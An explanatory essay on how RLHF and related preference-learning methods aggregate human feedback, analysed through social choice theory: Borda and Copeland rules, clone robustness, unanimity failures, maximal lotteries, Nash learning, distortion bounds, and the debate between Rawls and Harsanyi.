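Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a total called the loss, to which each comparison adds ln(1 + e<sup>r(loser) − r(winner)</sup>). The loss is small when winners score well above losers.

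The third step maximises the average score minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The larger β is, the more the model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

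### Why the scores follow Borda's ranking

Suppose the developer has unlimited labels, compares every pair of answers equally often and lets the reward model give each answer any score at all. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change in r(A) cannot reduce it, so the slope of the loss with respect to r(A) is zero. That slope is proportional to the sum, over all the other answers, of

(predicted share who prefer A) − (actual share who prefer A)

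A's average predicted win rate must therefore equal its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted win rate increases with r(A). If we count each answer as tying with itself, the curve linking reward to predicted win rate is the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

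In the hundred-person example, B wins 65.5 per cent of its comparisons, A wins 55.5 per cent and C wins 29 per cent. If we set C's score to 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.04 for B and 0.76 for A.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 43% |
| A over C | 51% | 68% |
| B over C | 91% | 74% |

Every prediction is off by 17 percentage points, but the errors cancel out in each option's average. The reward model predicts that most people prefer B to A, but 60 of the 100 actually prefer A. No other scores could match all three rows, because scores that matched the first and third would imply that 94 per cent of people prefer A to C.

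Without C, the only comparison would be A against B, and A would score higher. Borda's method violates independence in the same way in elections, but here the "candidates" are whichever answers the developer happened to generate.

The third step can turn a modest lead into a large one. If the language model originally gave the three answers equally often, setting β to 1 makes it give B 48 per cent of the time and A 36 per cent. Setting β to 5 raises B to 80 per cent and cuts A to 19 per cent.

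Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule, adopted here by accident, as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority likes best. B is one such broadly acceptable answer, since 91 people rank it first or second. The traditional complaint about the rule is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

A more serious weakness is that comparisons show little about how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but greatly harms the students who need the money.

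If people instead rated answers on a common scale, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average rating. In the hundred-person example, it would rank the options by total value, so B would still come first but C would come second instead of last. This requires comparing one person's ratings with another's. RLHF avoids that comparison, but as a result it sometimes chooses answers with much lower total welfare. Like other uses of Borda's method, RLHF also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences.

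### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Some developers ask several people to label each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this, treating the minority's labels as noise. This changes the voting rule, because every win rate becomes either 0 or 1 and an answer's average win rate depends only on how many other answers it beats. The result is Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

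In the hundred-person example, A wins two such votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, because no other option can win as many votes.

But it treats A's 51 to 49 victory over C exactly like B's 91 to 9 victory. If two of the 51 people switched to ranking C, A, B, the majorities would form a cycle and each option would win once. All three would get the same score, and the third step would leave the language model unchanged. If the minority's labels were kept, B would still lead with 64.5 per cent. A developer who discards those labels to reduce noise is therefore also choosing between two voting rules.

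### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often produces the same answer in many wordings. Under Borda's rule, the number of versions can affect the result even if nobody cares which version they get. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of B to the hundred-person example, and people are evenly divided between any two versions of B. A now beats four opponents by 60 to 40, so its win rate rises to 58.2 per cent. Each version of B wins only half of its comparisons with the other versions, so its win rate falls to 56.2 per cent. A overtakes B although nobody's opinion has changed. Adding three copies of A would also put A ahead, whereas extra copies of C would increase B's lead.

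Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard RLHF has this problem even when the new answer is only approximately the same as an old one. Their remedy represents answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together, and gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. An answer's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other answer in the data, and training weights each comparison by the product of its two answers' weights.

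For example, suppose the space is a unit square with answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third answer at (0.9, 1) reduces the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer keeps only 0.025, and its near-duplicate gets 0.395. The pair counts for slightly more than the original did alone, and the closer the two answers are, the smaller this change. In the hundred-person example, B comes first again if its four versions share the weight that B had on its own.

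Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of labeler who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance scored highest at first, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-duplicates. Adding them hardly changed the scores under the weighted method.

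The researchers built this test to show the problem, so it doesn't measure how often near-duplicates distort real reward models. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas a freshly generated answer usually appears in only one comparison. The method needs a reliable measure of similarity, too. It assumes that people value similar answers similarly, which fails if adding the word "not" barely moves an answer in the space but reverses its meaning. Similarly, Halpern and colleagues note that the repair removes the need to find duplicates, but the developer must still decide when two answers count as close.

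### Contradicting a unanimous preference

The Borda result holds when the reward model can give each answer any score. But a reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from an answer's features, and changing how it scores one answer changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods can produce a reward model of this kind that ranks one answer above another that everyone prefers. An unrestricted reward model never does this, because the answer everyone prefers has the higher Borda score.

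A numerical version of their argument uses six answers scored on detail and warmth. Sixty people value each point of warmth twice as much as a point of detail. The other 40 want as little detail as possible.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long 1 | 201 | 100 | 401 | −201 |
| Long 2 | 200 | 100 | 400 | −200 |
| Medium 1 | 101 | 100 | 301 | −101 |
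| Medium 2 | 100 | 100 | 300 | −100 |
| Short 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Short 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All 100 people prefer Short 2 to Short 1. But the best-fitting reward model adds about 0.26 per 100 points of detail and only about 0.01 per 100 points of warmth, so Short 1 gets the higher score.

The model misranks the two short answers because of the 12 comparisons between answers of different lengths. People split 60 to 40 on each of these, so the model fits them best if it scores long answers above medium ones by about as much as it scores medium ones above short ones. Long and medium answers differ only in detail, by about 100 points, while medium and short answers differ by about 100 points in detail and another 100 in warmth. The two score gaps can be equal only if warmth has almost no weight. Ranking the two short answers correctly would require giving warmth more weight than detail, which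 would worsen the fit to the 12 comparisons. It would also barely reduce the loss on the short pair, because those answers differ by only one point on each feature.

Training on majority labels doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues showed that it recovers the majority's ranking whenever the reward model is able to produce that ranking. But any rule that uses only the direction of each majority, including Copeland's, can still contradict a unanimous preference when the features limit which rankings are possible. Their own rule therefore makes unanimity a separate requirement:

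1. Keep only the rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Count how many head-to-head majority votes each answer wins.
3. Put first the answer with the most wins, out of those that come first in at least one remaining ranking.
4. Fill second place in the same way, given the choice of first place, and continue down the list.

This rule is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. Besides respecting unanimous preferences, it guarantees first place to any answer that more than half of the people rank first, and a winning answer can't lose by rising in somebody's ranking. A computer can find the result fairly quickly by solving a series of small linear programs.

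For the six answers, the rule returns exactly the ranking of the 60 people, with Short 2 above Short 1. The 40 have no influence on any comparison where the groups disagree. The rule also produces only an order, but the third step of RLHF depends on how far apart the scores are, so a developer would still have to decide how strongly a 60 to 40 split should affect the language model compared with a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues present their results as a framework for comparing methods and did not try to outperform existing RLHF.

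Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, but the added flexibility may not prevent violations of unanimity. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters, although larger models require more elaborate counterexamples. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network that language models use.

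They had more success changing the data. If comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, and the two answers in each comparison are equally far apart, ordinary training of a weighted-sum reward model does respect unanimity. Both conditions matter, since they also found a failure where the directions were evenly spread but the distances were unequal. In the example with six answers, almost all the comparisons involve large differences in detail, which is an imbalance of this kind. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling. Covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more, and no real dataset will be perfectly even.

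Thousands of labelers almost never agree unanimously, so Hollender and Kraiczy show why unanimity still matters by treating principles, rather than people, as the voters. Developers often ask labelers, or another AI model, to judge answers by a few written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. With two or three principles, unanimity is common, and violating it means clearly making a mistake by giving a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful. The proofs show that such cases exist, but neither Hollender and Kraiczy nor Ge and colleagues measured how often working reward models get them wrong.

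### Does RLHF satisfy the majority criteria after all?

RLHF's practical success needs explaining, given how many criteria it fails. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the failures disappear because of how developers collect labels. Labels are expensive, so a developer usually asks only one person about each pair of answers. Suppose exactly one labeler judges each pair, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Every win rate is then 0 or 1, as with majority labels, and Borda's rule gives the same ranking as Copeland's. RLHF therefore puts the Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one, and reproduces the labelers' ranking if the labels form a complete ranking without cycles.

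The assumption of a single label per pair is realistic for much of the data. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of its process, in which labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, each with one label.

This conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, though, because each "majority" is one person. Suppose a developer picks a random member of the hundred for each of the three comparisons. A wins both of its comparisons 31 per cent of the time, B wins both of its own 36 per cent of the time, and C wins both 4 per cent of the time. In the remaining 29 per cent of cases, the labels form a cycle. RLHF therefore finds the Condorcet winner of the labels whenever there is one. But that winner is B more often than A, even though A is the Condorcet winner among the hundred people. If one labeler ranks all three options, RLHF adopts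 that person's ranking.

The other assumption, that the reward model can give each answer any score, is less realistic. In practice, a reward model learns from many similar prompts, each labeled by different people. It will probably average their judgments, which produces Borda's rule. The theorem may therefore explain less about RLHF's success than its premise suggests. A simpler explanation is that most people agree about which answer is better on many questions, and nearly every voting rule then gives the same result.

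Under the same assumption, Xiao and colleagues found that RLHF can still violate unanimity. If three labels form a cycle, all three answers get equal scores, even though the only label for each pair favours one answer. They call RLHF's success on the majority criteria "largely incidental", a result of saving money on labels. If developers start collecting several labels per pair, they recommend converting them to majority labels, which makes the voting rule Copeland's by design. Copeland's rule meets all the criteria they consider, but the theorem of Ge and colleagues shows that this holds only for an unrestricted reward model.

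### Should these criteria bind AI training?

One reason to take the social-choice criteria seriously is that RLHF cannot avoid aggregating preferences. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should do this deliberately, using decades of research on social choice. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the possible answers to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before they reach the reward model. They expect this to make systems fairer, more widely accepted, and less likely to overlook something important.

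Micha (2025), in a one-page statement with the same title as the earlier paper, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, questions whether disagreement among labelers is always noise. The Bradley–Terry formula treats labels as noisy measurements of one true ranking, which makes sense if labelers are judging whether a sum is correct. But if they disagree because they have different values, there may be no true ranking to estimate, and the developer needs another standard for judging the result. Micha concludes that it may be time to reconsider the algorithms in use.

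But Conitzer and colleagues do not claim that every classic criterion carries over. They think robustness to near-duplicates matters much more for chatbots than for choosing a restaurant, because chatbot answers are often alike. They are less sure about anonymity, the requirement that a rule treat all voters equally, since a developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced labelers or to those who judge independently. They also consider it an open question whether democratic norms apply to AI training at all.

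A more sceptical argument is that the criteria demand too much. A voting rule can fail one because of a single contrived set of preferences that no real population resembles. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of voting rules and auctions trained from data, An and Du (2026) point out that such worst-case standards can exclude methods that work well on realistic data. They still suggest building the criteria into training where possible and using them to audit the finished system, partly because a trained rule can fail unnoticed when the data change.

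Even with Hollender and Kraiczy's ideal data, a reward model can fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, but they doubt that it should meet this criterion. If two groups hold opposing views, the criterion makes the model completely match one group's views when that group's share is 51 per cent, and the other's when that share falls to 49 per cent. In many applications, a compromise that shifts gradually with the groups' sizes would be better.

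These arguments support treating the criteria differently. Violating the Condorcet criterion has a benefit in RLHF, since Borda's rule favours answers that many people find acceptable, and a developer could defend that choice. Nobody benefits when a reward model contradicts a unanimous preference or changes its ranking because one answer appeared in four wordings. Those failures are worth fixing where practical, although a developer should first find out how often they occur.

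Xiao and colleagues point out that the classic criteria concern the choice of a winner or a ranking, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. If 60 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, a model that always gives that answer ignores the other 40 per cent. They propose that the probability of each answer should reflect the share of people who prefer it. In the hundred-person example, the model would give A 51 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 9 per cent. They prove that the scores from standard RLHF do not generally produce such a distribution.

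## Choosing by lottery, and measuring the welfare a rule can lose

A language model can use chance to give each group its share of the answers. Chance can also help majority rule deal with Condorcet cycles. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other option or lottery beats it in expected majority margin.

### A game between options

An option's margin over another is the number of people who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. These are the margins in the hundred-person example:

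| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +20 | +2 |
| B | −20 | 0 | +82 |
| C | −2 | −82 | 0 |

Maximal lotteries come from a game in which two players each secretly name an option. Each player scores the margin of their own option over the other player's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player may always name the same option or choose at random with fixed probabilities. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that gives a player an expected score of at least zero, whatever the other player does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one exists.

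Here the answer is to name A every time. A's row has no negative numbers, and a player who sometimes names B or C loses on average to one who always names A. This is why a Condorcet winner always gets all the probability.

With Condorcet's three voters, the game has the same structure as rock, paper, scissors. Each option beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. A player who names A too often loses to one who names C, so the only safe plan is to name each option a third of the time.

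If the margins in a cycle differ, so do the probabilities. Suppose again that two of the 51 people switch to the ranking C, A, B, so that A beats B by 20, B beats C by 78 and C beats A by 2. With three options, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 78 per cent, B 2 per cent and C 20 per cent. An opponent who names C gains 2 against A 78 per cent of the time and loses 78 against B 2 per cent of the time, for an average gain of zero. The lottery chooses B only 2 per cent of the time, even though B still has by far the largest sum of values.

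Game theorists call this a maximin strategy because it maximises the player's lowest expected score over everything the opponent might do. It is unrelated to the maximin rule for group choice, which picks the option that is best for whoever is worst off. The lottery takes no account of who is worst off, because the players are imaginary and their scores are majority margins. In the original example, the lottery picks A, while the maximin rule picks C.

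Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't change the other options' probabilities, an advantage over Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still matter. If 51 of the hundred people slightly preferred a paraphrase of A to A, all of A's probability would move to the paraphrase.

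Maximal lotteries arguably avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) summarises a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that, under certain conditions on people's preferences between lotteries, only one rule treats all voters equally and meets versions of unanimity and independence. That rule's top choice is the maximal lottery. This doesn't contradict Arrow, because the rule compares lotteries, allows only some preferences between them, and can still give the group cyclic preferences. Condorcet's three voters produce such a cycle, but no option or lottery beats the maximal lottery.

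### Nash learning from human feedback

The list of possible answers to a prompt is far too long for a table of margins. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore make language models the players. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The aim is to find the model π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

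π* = arg max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>π′</sub> P(π preferred to π′)

When both players use π*, neither can gain by changing strategy, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this solution is the maximal lottery over all possible answers if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

A preference model can represent a cycle, which a single score per answer cannot. With enough data, its prediction for a pair also doesn't depend on which other answers the developer happened to compare, whereas a Borda score does. Training then repeats four steps:

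1. The model answers a prompt.
2. An opponent answers the same prompt.
3. The preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first answer.
4. Training makes the first answer more likely if that chance is above one half and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Munos and colleagues train the model against a blend of itself and the fixed starting model. A model that plays only against itself may go round in circles, like a player who answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, while one that plays only against the starting model learns to exploit that model's weaknesses. Munos and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where training can adjust each answer's probability separately, the model approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to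 the number of steps.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summarising text, using a larger language model, PaLM 2, rather than people to judge the summaries. The best version trained against a mixture of mostly the current model and a small share of the starting model. It beat a model trained with RLHF in 59.8 per cent of comparisons. The version trained by pure self-play won 48.9 per cent, and the version trained against the starting model alone won 14.8 per cent. The researchers say they did not set out to show that Nash learning is superior. Nash learning and RLHF relied on different learned models of preference, and 59.8 per cent was the best result among a dozen variants.

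Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the voting properties directly by training a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour. In their first simulated population, two in five people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and three in five ranked blue first, then red, then green. RLHF trained the model to say red almost every time, and a Nash-learning method trained it to say blue. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue. In a three-way cycle, RLHF arbitrarily settled on green, while the Nash-learning method gave each colour about a third of the time.

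These results confirm that both methods behave as the theory predicts, even in a real network, but they don't show which answer is better. Everybody in the first population ranked red first or second, while two in five ranked blue last, so a supporter of Borda's rule would be happy with red.

Researchers have since produced many variants. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats training as a game in which the players move in turn, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) empirically studies another variant, Direct Nash Optimization. The main practical drawback is that finding an equilibrium is harder than maximising a score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training needs conservative updates to converge. This extra work is sometimes unnecessary. For example, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026)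 proves that Nash learning and RLHF produce the same model when the payoff from each pair of answers is the difference between two scores.

### Measuring failure instead of passing or failing

Maximal lotteries meet the Condorcet criterion and Borda's rule does not, but this doesn't show how much welfare is lost under either. Distortion measures this loss. For a given population, it uses the ratio of the highest average utility that any choice could achieve to the average utility the rule delivers. The rule's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means the rule always delivers at least a third of the highest possible average utility.

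In the hundred-person example, choosing A gives a ratio of 624/364, or about 1.7. The ratio can be much larger. Suppose 51 people value A at 0.001 and B at 0, and 49 people value B at 1 and A at 0. Majority rule chooses A, and the ratio is about 960. Making the 51 people's preference even weaker would raise the ratio without limit while leaving every ranking the same.

Rankings therefore do very little to limit the welfare a rule can lose. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), without further assumptions no deterministic rule has bounded distortion, and with many voters the best random rule ignores the votes and gives every option an equal chance. Assuming that everyone's utilities add up to the same total helps somewhat, but the best deterministic rule is then plurality, which counts only first choices and which few theorists recommend. Borda's rule and every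 Condorcet rule still have infinite distortion under this assumption.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) get more useful results by assuming that people's choices are noisy. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and compares answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities multiplied by η in place of the reward model's scores. The parameter η measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. When η is 0, everyone chooses at random. When it is very large, everyone reliably picks the answer they like better, however slight the difference. At values in between, people who barely care choose almost at random, so the vote counts carry some information about intensity. In the case of the 51 and the 49, if η is 5, only 26 per cent of comparisons favour A, and B wins.

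Noise has the same effect in the hundred-person example. We can divide all the values by 9, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and set η to 4.6. The 60 people who slightly prefer A to B then choose A only 62 per cent of the time, and the 40 who strongly prefer B almost always choose it. B beats A by 62 to 38 and C by 70 to 30, so Nash learning chooses B, the option with the largest sum. A wins only if η is above about 17.

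### The limit for any rule, and who reaches it

If each person makes a single comparison, Gölz and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e<sup>−η</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−η</sup>)

For large η, this is about η/2. The proof constructs a population whose votes don't reveal the best answer. Suppose η is 4.6 and there are 1,000 people. Ten of them value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 990 value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.0043. The ten almost always choose the special answer, and the 990 choose it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50, and no rule can identify the special answer even with unlimited data. The special answer has a total value of 10, while each of the others has a total of about 4.3, so a rule that can only pick at random among many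 answers loses a factor of about 2.3.

Nash learning reaches this limit exactly. At equilibrium, its answers win at least half the time against any opponent, including the model with the highest average utility. Because of the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, each point of Nash learning's average utility adds at most η/4 to its win rate, and each point of the opponent's average utility lowers that win rate by at least the amount by which a best answer's win rate over a worst one exceeds one half. If Nash learning's average utility were too far below the opponent's, it would lose more than half the time, which the equilibrium rules out.

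RLHF without the drift penalty is Borda's rule, which compares each answer with the average opponent rather than the best one. The argument has to use the curve twice, once for the winner and once for the best answer, so the guarantee is the square of the limit. Gölz and colleagues also proved that the true worst case is at least about η when η is large, which is twice the figure for Nash learning.

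| Chance of choosing a worst answer over a best one | η | Nash learning's distortion | RLHF's distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.005% | 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The same mathematics applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes. When η is large, the top-ranked model could in theory be only about 1/η as useful to the average user as another model on the list.

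All these guarantees assume that η is the same for everyone. This assumption implicitly makes an interpersonal comparison, because it treats people who choose consistently as people who care a lot. A careful labeler who always picks the slightly more accurate answer would look just like someone with a great deal at stake.

### Restoring the drift penalty

When the penalty applies, Gölz and colleagues compare each trained model with the best model that stays equally close to the starting model. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee for any starting model and any penalty strength. RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with η, and it is unbounded if the developer's choices of the two answers in each pair are correlated.

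For example, suppose η is 10 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. Of 10,000 people, 9,998 value Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. The other two value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. X is worth 500 times as much as Y on average. But Y wins about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with Z, while X wins only about 2.2, because the two people who value Y choose it over Z often enough to outweigh everyone else's preference for X over Y. If almost all the comparisons involve Z, the reward model gives Y a slightly higher score than X.

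Without the penalty this would be harmless, since Z has the highest score and the model would always produce it. But if the starting model almost never produces Z, the penalty can keep Z rare, and training then moves probability from X to Y. Nash learning would choose X over Y because 73 per cent of people prefer X to Y.

This case depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to give. Developers often collect comparisons of the starting model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be in that setting. Nash learning also needs an accurate prediction of how people would choose between X and Y, a pair they rarely compare in this example. The theory assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the error in its guarantee grows as the rarest answer becomes rarer.

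### Using more information about people

The limit applies to a rule that gives everyone the same lottery. A chatbot that knows something about its users can do better. If half the users want one answer and half want another, any single lottery over the two answers satisfies half of them on average, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can satisfy everyone.

If groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning on each one. Overlap makes this harder, because a person who is both a student and a nurse still gets one answer, and K groups can overlap in up to 2<sup>K</sup> ways. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that keeps one lottery for each group. When a user makes a comparison, the method combines the lotteries of all the groups that user belongs to, then updates them. With enough data, every group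 gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Rating four coffees is very different from open-ended conversation. The developer must also choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them.

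Asking each person more questions can also help. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 vote. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences under fairly mild conditions.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) instead assumes that people's departures from the average utility are symmetric. It keeps a single reward model but changes the loss, so that training counts only whether the model ranks each pair as the labeler did, not how confidently. Under the symmetry assumption, the answer that most people choose from each pair also has the higher average utility, so the method recovers the correct order. Standard RLHF can get the order wrong even then, because it gives less weight to people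 whose choices are nearly certain.

In a test that did not assume symmetry, using simulated people modelled on real ones, the sign estimator disagreed with the population's true average preferences on 8 per cent of pairs, compared with 12 per cent for standard RLHF. But it fails on the example Aouad and colleagues use to criticise RLHF. In one version, 70 per cent of people gain 1 from an answer and 30 per cent lose 9. The average effect is a loss of 2, but the answer still wins 51 per cent of comparisons, because the 30 per cent can do no more than reject it every time. These preferences aren't symmetric, so the sign estimator follows that majority and makes the same mistake as RLHF.

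### Random answers, bare majorities and rare disasters

People may not accept a decision made by lottery. A town that drew lots between two road schemes would have trouble explaining the result to the losers, and patients who asked the same medical question could reasonably object to getting different advice. Chance is less new in chatbots, which already vary their answers. Neither Munos and colleagues nor Maura-Rivero and colleagues asked people whether they would accept an answer chosen this way.

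How often the question arises depends on how common cycles are. They seem fairly uncommon in elections, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues concede that a Condorcet winner may be rare among all possible texts. They argue that this matters little if the model stays within the Smith set, the smallest set of answers that all beat every answer outside it. A random choice from that set seems harmless when the answers are different summaries of the French Revolution, but it is harder to defend when they are opposing positions on abortion.

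When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives minorities nothing. Munos and colleagues present stability as an advantage of Nash learning, because in a nearly balanced cycle a small change in group sizes changes the probabilities only slightly. But with two answers and no drift penalty, Nash learning has the same abrupt switch at 50 per cent that made Hollender and Kraiczy doubt the majority criterion. Drawing one person at random and following their preference would instead change the odds gradually.

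Distortion also shares a weakness with the criteria it was meant to improve on, since one contrived population can determine a rule's score. The lower bound relies on a population in which the votes of a tiny, passionate minority exactly balance those of a nearly indifferent majority. Brodkey and colleagues proved that when almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the drift penalty allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Although Nash learning has the better guarantee, it may therefore not produce more welfare on ordinary prompts. Finding out would require measuring people's utilities directly, as the coffee ratings did, for the kinds of answers chatbots give.

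Distortion measures only average utility, so a rule with a perfect score can still leave some people with an option they value little. In the hundred-person example, a rule that chooses B achieves the best possible ratio of 1, but nine people get an option they value at 1 when they could have had one they value at 5. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks instead at how each participant or group affects the others.

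## Should the worst-off come first? The arguments over maximin

In the hundred-person example, maximin selects C because nine people would do badly under B. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for putting the worst-off first. The economist John Harsanyi used a thought experiment nearly the same as Rawls's to argue for choosing the highest average instead.

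### Rawls's original position

Rawls asks which principles people would agree on for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. He calls this situation the original position, and their lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, people behind the veil don't know their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. Nobody can favour principles that suit their own case, so Rawls considers whatever they agree on to be fair.

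He argues that they would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes in full. One gives everybody the same basic liberties. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". This last requirement, the difference principle, is the part that resembles maximin. The basic liberties and fair opportunity take priority over it, so a society may not give up either to raise the incomes of the poor.

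The difference principle also applies only to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, tax system and labour market. It doesn't tell a hospital who should get a dose of medicine. It compares people by their shares of primary goods, which are things that are useful whatever a person's aims, such as income and wealth, rather than by how satisfied they are. The values in the hundred-person example measure what people think of a single decision, so Rawls's theory doesn't imply that the group must choose C.

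Rawls borrowed maximin from decision theory, where it means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. He accepted that this is usually a poor way to make decisions, but thought it reasonable when the chooser has no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure, and faces alternatives with outcomes that hardly anyone could accept. He believed the original position met all three conditions. A society that maximised average utility might restrict some people's liberty for the benefit of the rest, and someone behind the veil could turn out to be one of those whose liberty was restricted.

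This is a good argument against unrestricted utilitarianism, but it gives little support to the difference principle. A society that protected the same liberties, guaranteed everyone a decent minimum income, and maximised average utility above that would also avoid intolerable outcomes. Rawls came to defend the difference principle on other grounds. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things".

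One of those other reasons is reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls takes equal division as the benchmark for fair cooperation. Suppose equal shares would give everyone 4, and paying some people more would raise output so that half the population has 9 and the other half 6. The difference principle supports this change because everyone gains. It rules out a further change to 12 and 5, even though everyone would still have more than 4 and the average would rise. The worse-off half would be giving up 1 so that people who already had more could gain 3.

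### Harsanyi's answer behind the same veil

Harsanyi had published a version of this thought experiment in 1953, before Rawls. His chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone in the society and maximises expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In the hundred-person example, the expected values are 3.64 for A, 6.24 for B and 4.09 for C, so this chooser picks B. When the population is fixed, the option with the highest average utility also has the largest sum, so Harsanyi's chooser is a utilitarian.

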